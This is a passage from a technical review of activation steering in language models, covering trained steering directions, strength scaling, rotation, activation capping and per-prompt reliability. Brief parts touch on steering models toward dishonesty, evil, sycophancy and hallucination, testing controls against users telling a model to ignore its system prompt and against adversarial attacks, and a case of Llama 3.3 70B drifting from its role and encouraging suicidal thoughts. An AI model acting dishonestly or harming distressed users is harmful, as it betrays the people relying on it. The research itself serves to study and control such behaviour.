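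The suppression scores weaken the argument that the negative end needs its own training. On Gemma-2, vectors trained only at positive strengths suppressed concepts slightly better than RePS vectors did. RePS vectors did better only on the two Gemma-3 models, by about 0.1. This may be partly because RePS trains the negative end by removing v, whereas the test subtracts a multiple of v. Also, suppressing a concept such as gambling only requires a reply without gambling in it. Training both ends might well help more when a slider has to produce an opposite quality, but this experiment didn't test that.

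A slider suppresses a behaviour more reliably than a written ban when users tell the model to ignore its system prompt. In a test of 20 simple rules, such as writing in Spanish or using emojis, a ban placed before the request scored 0.275 on the 27B model, and one placed after it scored 0.135. RePS scored 0.734 and the language-modelling vector scored 0.700.

For the same concept, the two losses produce vectors with high cosine similarity. They seem to fail differently when the strength is too high. RePS vectors tend to give coherent fragments and language-modelling vectors repeated words, although the judge's fluency scores for the two are nearly the same. Here too, the vectors that steered less well, the language-modelling ones, were better at detecting concepts in text.

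### Requiring opposite shifts

All these losses need written replies. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) instead trains a two-ended control from only two contrasting words. The training data are 800 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they include "You are honest" or "You are dishonest". Each prompt stops before the model replies, and the training signal is the gap between the model's internal states for the two prompts.

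Let d be that gap with the control at zero. Let δ₊ be the change in the gap when the control is at +1, and δ₋ the change at −1. Training tries to make this number as negative as possible:

a = cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d) × c

The factor c, between 0 and 1, is the share of the changes that falls within a small set of relevant directions. Suppose d = (1, 0) and c = 1. If the changes are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), one setting widens the gap and the other narrows it, so a = −1. If both are (0.5, 0), a = +1. If they are (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), they are opposite but perpendicular to the honesty axis, so a = 0.

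A vector added to both prompts would cancel in the subtraction, at least at the layer that receives it. AntiPaSTO therefore makes small adjustments to the weight matrices that write to the residual stream, instead of adding one direction as a slider usually does. The adjustments rotate the matrices' inputs one way at +1 and the other way at −1, while the original weights stay frozen. Swapping the two settings leaves a unchanged, so Clark has to check after training which end is the honest one.

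Clark designed the rest of the loss around three ways in which training can fail.

- The text becomes incoherent. A penalty limits how much probability can move between tokens. When the model is certain of the next token the limit is about 9%, and it loosens as the model becomes less certain.
- The control makes the model more emphatic without changing its mind, so that "no" becomes a firmer "no". A second penalty requires the preference between two continuations to rise at one setting and fall at the other.
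- Training pushes the internal states far apart along dimensions that the model hardly uses, which improves the score and does nothing useful. The factor c discourages this, as does the limit on moving probability.

The main test used 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with values such as loyalty. On Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2 on Clark's measure, which rewards intended changes of answer and penalises unintended ones. An engineered prompt scored 13.0, a simple prompt 4.5 and activation addition 0.0. The zero is weak evidence about computed directions in general, because activation addition changed no answers and may have been too weak.

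The slider was not very specific to honesty. It changed 29.9% of the answers it was meant to change and 47.0% of the answers to control questions on topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours. Simple prompting changed only 13.4% of the control answers. In a separate test on OLMo-3-7B-Think, moving the slider from −1 to +1 shifted the honesty score by 0.8 and the arithmetic score by 1.0. Some of the effect seems to be a general change in the model's answers, not one specific to honesty.

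Results also varied a lot between random seeds. The negative end often broke down sooner than the positive one, and which end was harder to steer depended mostly on the seed. Gemma-3-12B reached 43.9 after a search over settings, but Llama-3.1-8B never got above 9.4.

### Letting the strength vary by token

Written instructions are still the benchmark for sliders, so Heyman and Vandeputte studied how an instruction changes the model's activations. They ran the same reply through the model with and without the instruction, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the difference was large at some tokens, such as sentence breaks and points where the reply could turn sycophantic or not, and close to zero at others. By contrast, an ordinary slider adds the same amount at every token.

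Their Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) adds a learned gate:

h' = h + α λ(h) v, with λ(h) = ReLU(h · w + b)

The vector w and the number b determine how strongly each token receives the direction v, and the user still sets α. Training adjusts v, w and b together, either to maximise the probability of replies that the model wrote under the instruction or to minimise the squared difference between the steered activations and those that the instruction produces. For each trait, the team sampled 1,000 replies and discarded those that a judge found incoherent or lacking the trait.

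They then raised each method's strength until coherence fell to 80 out of 100, and compared how strongly the replies showed three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). These are the scores out of 100 for steering at a single layer.

| Direction | Strength | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Same at every token | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Trained on replies | Same at every token | 72.5 | 88.4 | 69.5 |
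| Trained to match activations | Same at every token | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Trained to match activations | Gated | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

The gate helps on all three models, but prompting produces more coherent text than gated steering at a single layer. At the coherence that prompting reaches, single-layer gated steering scored 66.8, 74.7 and 60.9, while prompting scored 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6. Steering at every layer raised the scores to 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9, above prompting on all three models. When steering at every layer, a constant strength did nearly as well as a gate.

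Wu and colleagues also tried gates and found negligible gains. In Heyman and Vandeputte's AxBench results, a gate raised the single-layer score on the 2B model from 0.504 to 0.618 when they trained on replies, but made almost no difference on the 9B model when they trained to match activations (0.903 without it and 0.900 with it). So whether a gate helps seems to depend on the loss and the model.

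*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to think that steering can imitate a prompt. It proves that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token's activation can give an attention head the same output as adding a prompt token. The proof doesn't guarantee that one fixed direction will work for every input. On a test of formatting instructions, Gemma-2-9B followed 66.1% with the single-layer gated version and 85.7% with prompting. Some of those instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a slider trained for "sections" in general can't specify.

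PSR also does little to train the negative end of the slider. The gate is never negative, so only α can reverse the direction, and Heyman and Vandeputte found that training on positive examples alone was enough.

### What training buys, and how it can miss the concept

On AxBench, directions trained with the language-modelling loss score roughly two to four times as high as the difference of means. Most of the gain comes from training at all, and the choice of loss matters less, except that BiPO scores poorly. Training doesn't always help, though, since on Qwen2.5-7B the difference of means beat both trained directions that used a constant strength.

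Most of the effort goes into preparing the data and tuning. Computing a difference of means takes seconds once the activations have been collected. RePS takes five to eight minutes per concept, but Wu and colleagues first ran 72 tuning trials for each combination of method and loss on the smaller models, and 168 on the larger ones. They also needed another model to write the concept replies. AntiPaSTO doesn't need written replies, but it takes about an hour on one A100 GPU for a 4B model.

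A trained direction can pick up the wrong thing, as a computed one can. Gradient descent can use any difference between the preferred and rejected replies that lowers the loss, and 72 pairs are not many for a vector of several thousand numbers. In the *Song of Ice and Fire* example, the preferred reply is a flowing paragraph of gambling metaphors and the rejected one is a plain list of names. A vector could reduce the loss on that pair by favouring paragraphs over lists, or flowery prose over plain, without representing gambling. Training both ends of the slider doesn't prevent this, because the negative end could favour lists.

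Reply length can also distort scoring. Wu and colleagues got high steering scores when they trained without the token that marks the end of a reply, and they suspect that the judge gave higher scores to longer answers. Matching the two replies in length and format would remove these shortcuts from the training data, but it would not correct a judge's bias toward longer answers.

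## Setting the layer, the scale and the working range

After computing or training a direction, a researcher still has to choose a layer and a range of strengths for the slider. The raw value of α is a poor guide to both choices, because the same α can have no effect at one layer and ruin the text at another.

### Why the same strength has different effects

In most current transformers, each attention and feed-forward step starts by rescaling the residual stream to a standard length. The step therefore responds to the stream's direction, and the effect of an added vector depends on its length relative to the stream's. Adding a vector of length 20 at right angles to a stream of length 40 turns the stream by about 27 degrees, while the same vector turns a stream of length 400 by only about 3 degrees.

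The stream's length varies with depth and between model families, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out, and it also grows with model size, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026). The usual remedy is to state the strength as a fraction of that length:

h' = h + α‖h‖v

Here v has length 1 and ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, so α = 0.1 always adds a vector a tenth as long. Some researchers use the length at each token, and others use the layer's typical length.

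A raw difference of means is also longer for some concepts than for others, so α = 1 is a bigger push for those concepts. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) handles both problems by rescaling the directions for seven behaviours to their average length at the given layer, m, and reporting the relative strength η = |α|m/r, where r is the typical length of the stream.

A full stream length can be too large a unit, though. In the vision-language model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) studies, the stream's average length is 244 to 391 at the steered layers, while the directions' lengths are 33 to 59. Adding one full stream length would therefore move an activation about seven times as far as any contrast in the data. If the unit is the direction's own length, α = 1 moves an activation by the average gap between the two groups of texts, which is a more natural place to start.

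Equal fractions of the activation length don't guarantee equal effects either. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scales the push with the activation length, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and 188 at layer 24. It attributes the collapse of the text at layer 24 to the push being 2.5 times as long. But the push was the same size relative to the activation at both layers, so layer 24's position near the output may have been part of the problem. Normalising the strength suggests sensible values, but researchers still have to test them.

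### Reading a strength-response curve

To draw a strength-response curve, a researcher fixes the direction and layer, generates replies to the same prompts at several strengths, and plots a concept score and a quality score against strength. For a slider with two ends, the strengths should include zero and negative values.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) give unusually full curves for the positive end. They computed a difference of means for each of 100 AxBench concepts and tried twelve strengths. At a strength of 1, the added vector is as long as the concept's highest reading in its training texts. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. Quality in the table is the harmonic mean of the instruction and fluency scores, which is low if either is low.

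| Strength | Qwen2.5-3B, concept | Qwen2.5-3B, quality | SmolLM3-3B, concept | SmolLM3-3B, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 1.77 | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 1.77 | 0.34 | 1.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 1.73 | 0.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
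| 6 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

On Qwen2.5-3B, strengths up to about 0.6 change neither the concept score nor the quality score much. The slider is useful between 0.8 and 1, where the concept score rises clearly and quality falls only a little. By 1.5 quality has almost halved, and from 2 upwards the text collapses.

The upper end of the working range depends on how much quality the user will give up. Someone who accepts a 20% loss in quality could set the slider as high as 1 on Qwen2.5-3B, which doubles the concept score. On SmolLM3-3B, they would have to stop at 0.6, which raises the concept score by less than 50%.

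Both concept scores eventually fall as the strength increases. At a strength of 6, SmolLM3-3B's output expresses the concept slightly less than it does with no slider, presumably because the text is too incoherent to convey any concept.

The curves are averages over 100 concepts. If the effect rises sharply at a different strength for each concept, the average will look more gradual than the effect of any single slider. The point where the collapse starts also depends on who rates the text. Human annotators matched the judge's fluency score exactly on only 42% of replies, and when they disagreed, they mostly rated the text as more fluent.

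### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the shape of such curves from a deliberately simple model. They make these assumptions:

- The vocabulary splits into equal, non-overlapping concepts, such as lowercase letters and uppercase letters.
- All the tokens in a context belong to one concept. A given next token has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts.
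- The model has no attention and no stack of layers. It stores a vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits, the scores that become next-token probabilities.
- Training has been perfect, so the model's probabilities match those in the data.
- The direction v is a difference of means between q contexts with the concept (the set P) and q contexts without it (the set N).

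Perfect training makes each logit equal to a log-probability plus a constant for the context. Adding αv to h therefore adds αM(z) to the logit of token z, up to a constant, where

M(z) = (1/q) [ Σ over P of log p(z | c) − Σ over N of log p(z | c) ]

M(z) is large if z is much more likely after contexts with the concept than after contexts without it. The steered probability of z is then proportional to

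p(z) × exp(αM(z))

Suppose a prompt has only three possible next words: "the" with M = 0, "happy" with M = 2 and "ecstatic" with M = 3. Steering towards joy changes their probabilities as follows.

| Strength | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Joy words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 49% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 91% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% | 99% |
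| 4 | 0% | 14% | 86% | 100% |

The next-token probability of "happy" rises to a peak and then falls as α increases, although "happy" is a joy word. A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the words the model would choose at that α. This average rises with α, so most tokens rise and then fall. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising, and those with the lowest M always fall. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that words outside the target concept peak earlier than words inside it, so there is a range of strengths in which the concept dominates and the model still has several words to choose from.

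**Concept presence.** The combined probability of the joy words rises throughout the range, along an S-shaped curve. This helps explain the dead zone, because a word whose probability rises from 0.01% to 0.1% is ten times as likely but will still hardly ever appear in a sample of replies.

**Cross-entropy.** This is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. For small strengths it increases by

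ΔCE ≈ ½α²V

where V is the variance of M over the model's next-token predictions, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α alone, so small pushes in either direction do harm, and doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the damage. The concept's probability, by contrast, starts by rising in proportion to α. In this model, then, gentle steering buys the most concept per unit of damage. The conclusion that steering always hurts owes a lot to the assumption of perfect training, since any change to a perfect predictor makes it worse.

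Real transformers also normalise the stream, which changes what happens at extreme strengths. As α grows, αv outweighs everything else in the stream, and the logits approach those that v alone would produce. The model then gives the same predictions whatever the prompt, so the cross-entropy levels off.

### The check on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, lying and medicine. The bumps appeared across models and concepts. The words that dominated at very high strengths usually fitted the concept, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at the extremes. Steering early layers matched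 the theory less well, and the dominant words were less often related to the concept.

The S-shaped curve for concept presence held less reliably, though reportedly more often than not. It was cleaner for joy than for lying. Some exceptions occurred because punctuation became the most probable token, so the model wrote strings of dashes or full stops with no concept words.

Another reason was that the judge made mistakes. When the team steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil", the score rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. A stricter rubric, with examples of what should not count, removed most of it. When a curve dips, it is therefore worth reading the replies before drawing conclusions about the model.

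The main rubric may also have made the curves look more S-shaped than a reader's scores would have. Any word linked to the concept counted, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a model repeating "ecstatic" would keep a perfect score. Castillo and colleagues asked whether the reply clearly incorporated the concept, which may be why their curves on Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B come back down.

### Choosing the layer and the limit

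The theory doesn't give a value for the strength α, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues draw from it a two-step procedure for choosing one. The researcher first finds the strength at which the output degenerates or no longer depends on the prompt, then searches lower strengths for the one that makes the concept most present while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit.

Raj's procedure also chooses the layer. He built difference-of-means directions for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. He scanned every layer at α = −1 and +1, took the nine layers around the best one, and tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 at each. The chosen layer was the one with the largest combined gain from the best positive and the best negative strength, so a layer that worked in only one direction would tend to lose. (Hoppe and colleagues instead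 chose layers for their personality sliders by how cleanly the activations separate high from low.)

Raj looked at side effects only after choosing the layer. Among the strengths at that layer, he kept those that were unlikely to lower the score on any of three general-knowledge and reasoning tests by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and picked the one that shifted the behaviour most. This order rules out layers with a slightly smaller gain, even if they do much less damage.

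He then froze each setting and tested it on fresh questions. The size of the behavioural effect carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets of questions. But with the 1-point budget, only 37.5% of the settings both moved the behaviour and stayed within budget on the fresh questions. The figure rose to 72.7% with a 3-point budget and 76.8% with a 5-point budget.

Some of the failures at 1 point may be due to the small number of test questions. If a slider corrects the model's answers to 2.5% of 1,500 questions and introduces errors on another 2.5%, the uncertainty in the score is already about one point. Raj also measured behaviour by the probabilities of two multiple-choice answers, so we can learn little from his limits about when free text becomes incoherent.

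### Adding a vector or rotating the activation

Adding a vector to an activation changes both the activation's direction and its length. *Angular Steering* (2025) proposed rotating the activation within a plane without changing its length, partly because addition is very sensitive to α.

In the earlier toy example, the stream is h = (2, 1, 0) and the direction is v = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The length of h is 2.24 and its reading along v is 0.6, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.27. Adding 5v gives (2, 4, 4), with a cosine of 0.93 and a length of 6. Rotating h toward v to the same angle gives (0.75, 1.49, 1.49), which points the same way as (2, 4, 4) but still has length 2.24.

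Addition also affects tokens unequally. For a stream ten times as long, (20, 10, 0), the same 5v raises the cosine only from 0.27 to 0.45. A method that rotates every token to a chosen cosine, γ, avoids this:

h' = ‖h‖ (γv + √(1 − γ²) u)

where u is the length-1 vector for the part of h at right angles to v.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, examined whether steering should keep an activation's length fixed. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They found that the information about these concepts is in the activation's direction, since probes given only the direction did about as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only the length did little better than chance.

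They also compared steering methods at matched angles. In one comparison they gave each token its own α, so that addition reached the same γ as rotation and only the lengths differed. Rotation did better on the target behaviour at small angles, but at large angles it raised perplexity much more than addition and lowered MMLU scores more. They also tested rotating to a fixed γ and then multiplying the length by a factor from 0.9 to 1.2. At γ = 0.7, a factor of 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in every repetition. Letting the length grow cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with little change in the behaviour.

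They suggest that a longer vector has room for other information. If h starts at right angles to v, rotating it to γ = 0.7 shrinks everything else in the stream to 71% of its former size, whereas addition leaves all of it in place. This can't fully explain the effect in models that normalise the stream, because the next step receives the same input whatever the vector's length. In those models, length matters because it determines how much weight later layers' outputs carry when added to the stream. Whatever the mechanism, a slider that needs large angles should probably let the length grow somewhat.

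### Activation capping

A slider with a fixed strength pushes every token, including those whose reading is already suitable. Activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), changes an activation only when its reading leaves the normal range.

The axis is itself a difference of means. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, it runs from the average activation when a model plays various characters to the average when it answers as its usual assistant self. If v is this direction at length 1 and τ is the lowest reading allowed, capping computes

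h' = h + max(0, τ − h · v) v

In the toy example, the reading is 0.6. With τ = 1, the rule adds 0.4v, which raises the reading to 1. A token with a reading of 3 is left unchanged. The user sets the minimum reading τ, and the rule calculates the strength for each token, which is zero if the reading is already at least τ.

The limit is meant to stop a model from drifting out of its assistant role over a long conversation. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress, its reading along the axis fell, and it eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed conversations like this with capping at every token, the harmful replies became less severe or disappeared. The replays reused the original user messages, so they don't show how users would have responded to the better replies. These were individual case studies, so they don't measure how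 often capping works.

### Models built to take a setting

All these methods add controls to a model that nobody trained to have them. Some researchers have started to build the controls in.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked positions within a block (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). Just before the output, the model rebuilds its stream as a sum of concept embeddings plus a remainder. Many of the embeddings have names because the training text carried labels from a library of over 33,000 concepts. A slider for a concept uses that concept's embedding, scaled to length 1 and written e, as the direction.

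Even with unit-length directions, the same strength shifts the output more for some concepts than for others. Madsen and colleagues therefore set the strength γ (not the cosine of the rotation formula) from the effect on the logits:

γ = τ / max over y of (e · W_y)

W_y is the row of weights that turns the stream into the logit of token y, and τ is now a target shift, the same for every concept. Suppose one unit of a "medical" direction raises the logit of its most affected token by 0.5, while one unit of a "legal" direction raises the logit of its most affected token by 2. With τ = 4, the strengths are 8 for the medical direction and 2 for the legal one. Each slider then adds 4 to its top token's logit, which multiplies that token's odds against an unaffected token by about 55.

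This puts different concepts on a common scale without a separate search for each. However, the formula covers only the direct path from the vector to the output. Steerling-8B adds the vector at several layers, and the vector then passes through non-linear steps, so the real shift can differ from τ. The formula also matches concepts only by their effect on the most affected token, although a concept may depend on many words.

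At the negative end of the slider, subtracting a direction lowers the logits of tokens that point along it but also raises those of tokens that point the other way. For a concept about publishing, subtraction promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Steerling-8B subtracts the direction from the stream and also applies a correction at the output that lowers only the logits of tokens aligned with the concept.

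*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports Guide Labs' own test on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. The test doesn't show how wide the working range is, because only one steered result is given and there is no curve across steering strengths.

Castillo and colleagues gave their model, Mancelle-3B, a separate input for concepts. During pretraining, an encoder receives a short list of features that the next stretch of text does or does not contain, drawn from 844 groups of sparse-autoencoder features. The part of the model that generates text can read from the encoder but can't change what it holds. They also spliced unrelated passages together at 15% of the boundaries between stretches. This made the preceding text a less reliable guide, so the model had to use the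 feature list. In normal use, the model predicts its own list for each stretch, and the slider moves that list towards a concept.

They compared it with Pythia-2.8B-SFT, an older model of similar size that they had fine-tuned for chat and steered with differences of means.

| Pythia strength | Concept | Quality | Mancelle-3B strength | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 1.44 | 0 | 0.27 | 1.33 |
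| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 3 | 0.37 | 1.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 1.11 | 0.03 | 6 | 1.31 | 1.19 |

On Pythia, raising the slider from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 and cut the combined fluency and instruction score from 1.01 to 0.25. Almost the whole transition happens between these two neighbouring settings, so using this slider would require much finer steps. On Mancelle-3B, the slider has little or no effect over a long range, then the concept score rises steeply with little loss of quality. The best setting is the highest one tested, so the results don't show where quality would collapse.

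The two strength scales measure different things, so only the pairs of scores are comparable. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages Pythia, because the team steered it only at layer 25 of 32, with default settings, and did not search for a better layer.

Castillo and colleagues got better results from a prompt than from the slider built into Mancelle-3B. They fine-tuned Pythia further on the steered conversations they had used for Mancelle-3B, with the concept written into the prompt. The resulting model scored 1.61 for the concept and 1.35 for quality, beating Mancelle-3B on both. However, Mancelle-3B's built-in control was harder to override. Optimised adversarial inputs cut the prompted model's concept score to 0.56, while Mancelle-3B still scored at least 1.06. Attacks that wrote directly into Mancelle-3B's internal layers did remove most of the effect.

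## Why a slider works on some inputs and fails on others

A strength-response curve averages over many prompts, so a slider with a good curve can still fail on a large share of them. To find out how large, researchers measure the effect on each prompt separately. Most of the evidence comes from questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. Let m be the logit of the first answer minus the logit of the second. The slider's effect on prompt i is then

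eᵢ = mᵢ with the slider − mᵢ without it

A reliable slider has a large average effect, a small spread around that average, and a low wrong-way share, which is the share of prompts where e is negative.

Suppose a slider raises m by 1.0 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 0.8 on the other 30. The average effect is still positive, at (70 × 1.0 − 30 × 0.8) / 100 = +0.46. A slider that raised m by 0.46 on every prompt would have the same average but be a much better tool. The standard deviation distinguishes the two, since it is 0.82 for the first slider and zero for the second. A wrong-way share near 50% can mean either that a slider does almost nothing or that it pushes hard in both directions, and the standard deviation helps distinguish these cases too.

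### Prompts that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic study of this, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They computed differences of means at the answer letters for 40 multiple-choice datasets, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. On each prompt, they tried seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to m as a function of strength. A negative slope means that the slider has the opposite of its intended effect on that prompt. The line is a crude summary, since the response to strength can bend or reverse.

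On several datasets, almost half of the slopes were negative. The slopes formed one cluster around a clearly positive value on a dataset about accepting correction, but two clusters on a dataset about preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. In some datasets with two clusters, one lay below zero.

The answer labels explain part of this. Some sliders worked better when "A" was the answer that showed the behaviour, others when it was "B", and most worked better with "Yes" than with "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data, which keeps the label out of the average direction but doesn't make the model respond equally to that direction under both labels.

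A vector that only pushes the model towards one answer letter can even look as if it strengthens the behaviour. Suppose a model favours "A" by 3 on every question, and favours the answer that shows the behaviour by 1. Then m is 4 when "A" shows the behaviour and −2 when "B" does, so the model picks that answer half the time. A vector that adds 3 to the logit of "B" makes m equal to 1 in both cases. Accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, although the vector is unrelated to the behaviour and lowers m on half the prompts.

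Something similar probably happened in later tests reported in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026). Adding a difference of means to Llama-2-7b-Chat raised the share of answers showing an interest in science from 48.2% to 78.4%, but only 49.8% of the prompts moved in the intended direction. Shares within 0.2 points of 50% recur across behaviours and methods in the paper, as one would expect if a vector pushed every prompt towards the same letter.

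Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the test prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that responded well without these instructions tended to respond well with them, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though the effects were usually smaller with the instructions. A slider carried over somewhat better between two kinds of prompt when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both. This is a problem because people often want a slider for behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

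### Seven ways of building the same slider

A better way of eliciting the behaviour might give a more reliable direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. They varied whether the training prompt ended with an answer already filled in, began with an instruction, or included five worked examples. They tested all seven combinations that use at least one of these features. They computed each direction from 250 training samples and tested it on 500 others.

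All seven prompt types had a positive average effect, and none clearly beat the rest. About a third of the test prompts moved the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun's thesis, which reports the same experiments in more detail, gives wrong-way shares of 29% to 43% depending on the prompt type. For the six most steerable datasets, the average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15, and between 9.5% and 22.5% of prompts moved the wrong way. For the six least steerable, about half the prompts moved the wrong way, and some prompt types had a negative average effect.

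The seven directions for a given behaviour were often quite different, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. They mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets, but not always on the same prompts. For some pairs of prompt types, the effects on individual prompts were negatively correlated. Two sliders with the same label and the same average effect can therefore fail on different users' prompts.

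Braun concludes that the unreliability comes from how the model represents the behaviour, so better training data can't fix it. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it varied the format of the prompts but kept the same underlying questions. In tests by Li and colleagues on Llama-2-7b-Chat, BiPO, which trains a fixed direction on whole replies, moved 62.9% of prompts the right way, compared with 53.5% for a difference of means. A better fixed direction therefore helps, but it still failed on more than a third of the prompts.

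### Two warning signs in the activations

Both of the predictors that Braun and colleagues tested use only the training activations, so a researcher can check them before steering anything.

**Agreement** measures how closely the contrast pairs' differences point the same way. It is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference v.

Suppose two pairs have differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarities are only 0.32. All four differences are equally long, but the second two mostly cancel when averaged. In Braun's data, a typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector for the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

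**Separation** measures how far apart the two classes lie along the slider's direction. Take the reading of every training activation along v and compute

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average readings of the two classes and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the classes hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

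Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher separation were each associated with larger effects and lower wrong-way shares. The link with effect size arises partly because Braun and colleagues added the raw average vector at a strength of 1. When the differences cancel, that vector is shorter and has less effect. The wrong-way share is the better test, because shortening the vector doesn't usually reverse its effect.

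Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts raised agreement considerably but didn't make the sliders more reliable. The added text probably contributes the same shift to every pair, whether or not that shift has much to do with the behaviour, so it is safer to compare agreement only between datasets with the same prompt format.

Separation can be misleading in a similar way. Braun also measured it along directions that classifiers had learned, and found almost no overlap even for behaviours that steered badly. But those classifiers were trained on only 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, where some direction will nearly always separate any two groups of points perfectly. Separation along a learned direction therefore means little unless the researcher measures it on new examples.

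A low score on either predictor is a good reason to rework or drop a slider, but a high score is not enough to deploy one without also measuring e on prompts like those it will be used on. The correlations come from one model and one way of computing directions, with no tested cut-off. The predictors also rank behaviours without identifying the prompts that will fail. Even among the six best datasets, roughly one prompt in ten to one in five moved the wrong way.

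### Traits that are already there, and traits that won't move

Sometimes a slider fails because the model already shows the trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built persona vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They tried strengths from 0 to 2.5 and had a judge score each trait from 0 to 100. They sorted the traits by their score without steering and by how much that score rose at the highest strength, averaged over the layers they tried.

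- A trait is *natural* if the unsteered score is at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points.
- It is *steerable* if the unsteered score is below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points, with an upward trend in at least one layer.
- It is *intractable* if the unsteered score is below 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points, or if the pipeline can't produce a usable direction.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
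|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Generic | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The generic row for gpt-oss-20b omits "evil" because the model refused to write the positive examples. In all, 28 of 53 traits are steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b.

Developers would want most of the natural traits. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable, including all six that both models show by default. Steering produced the largest gains on traits such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

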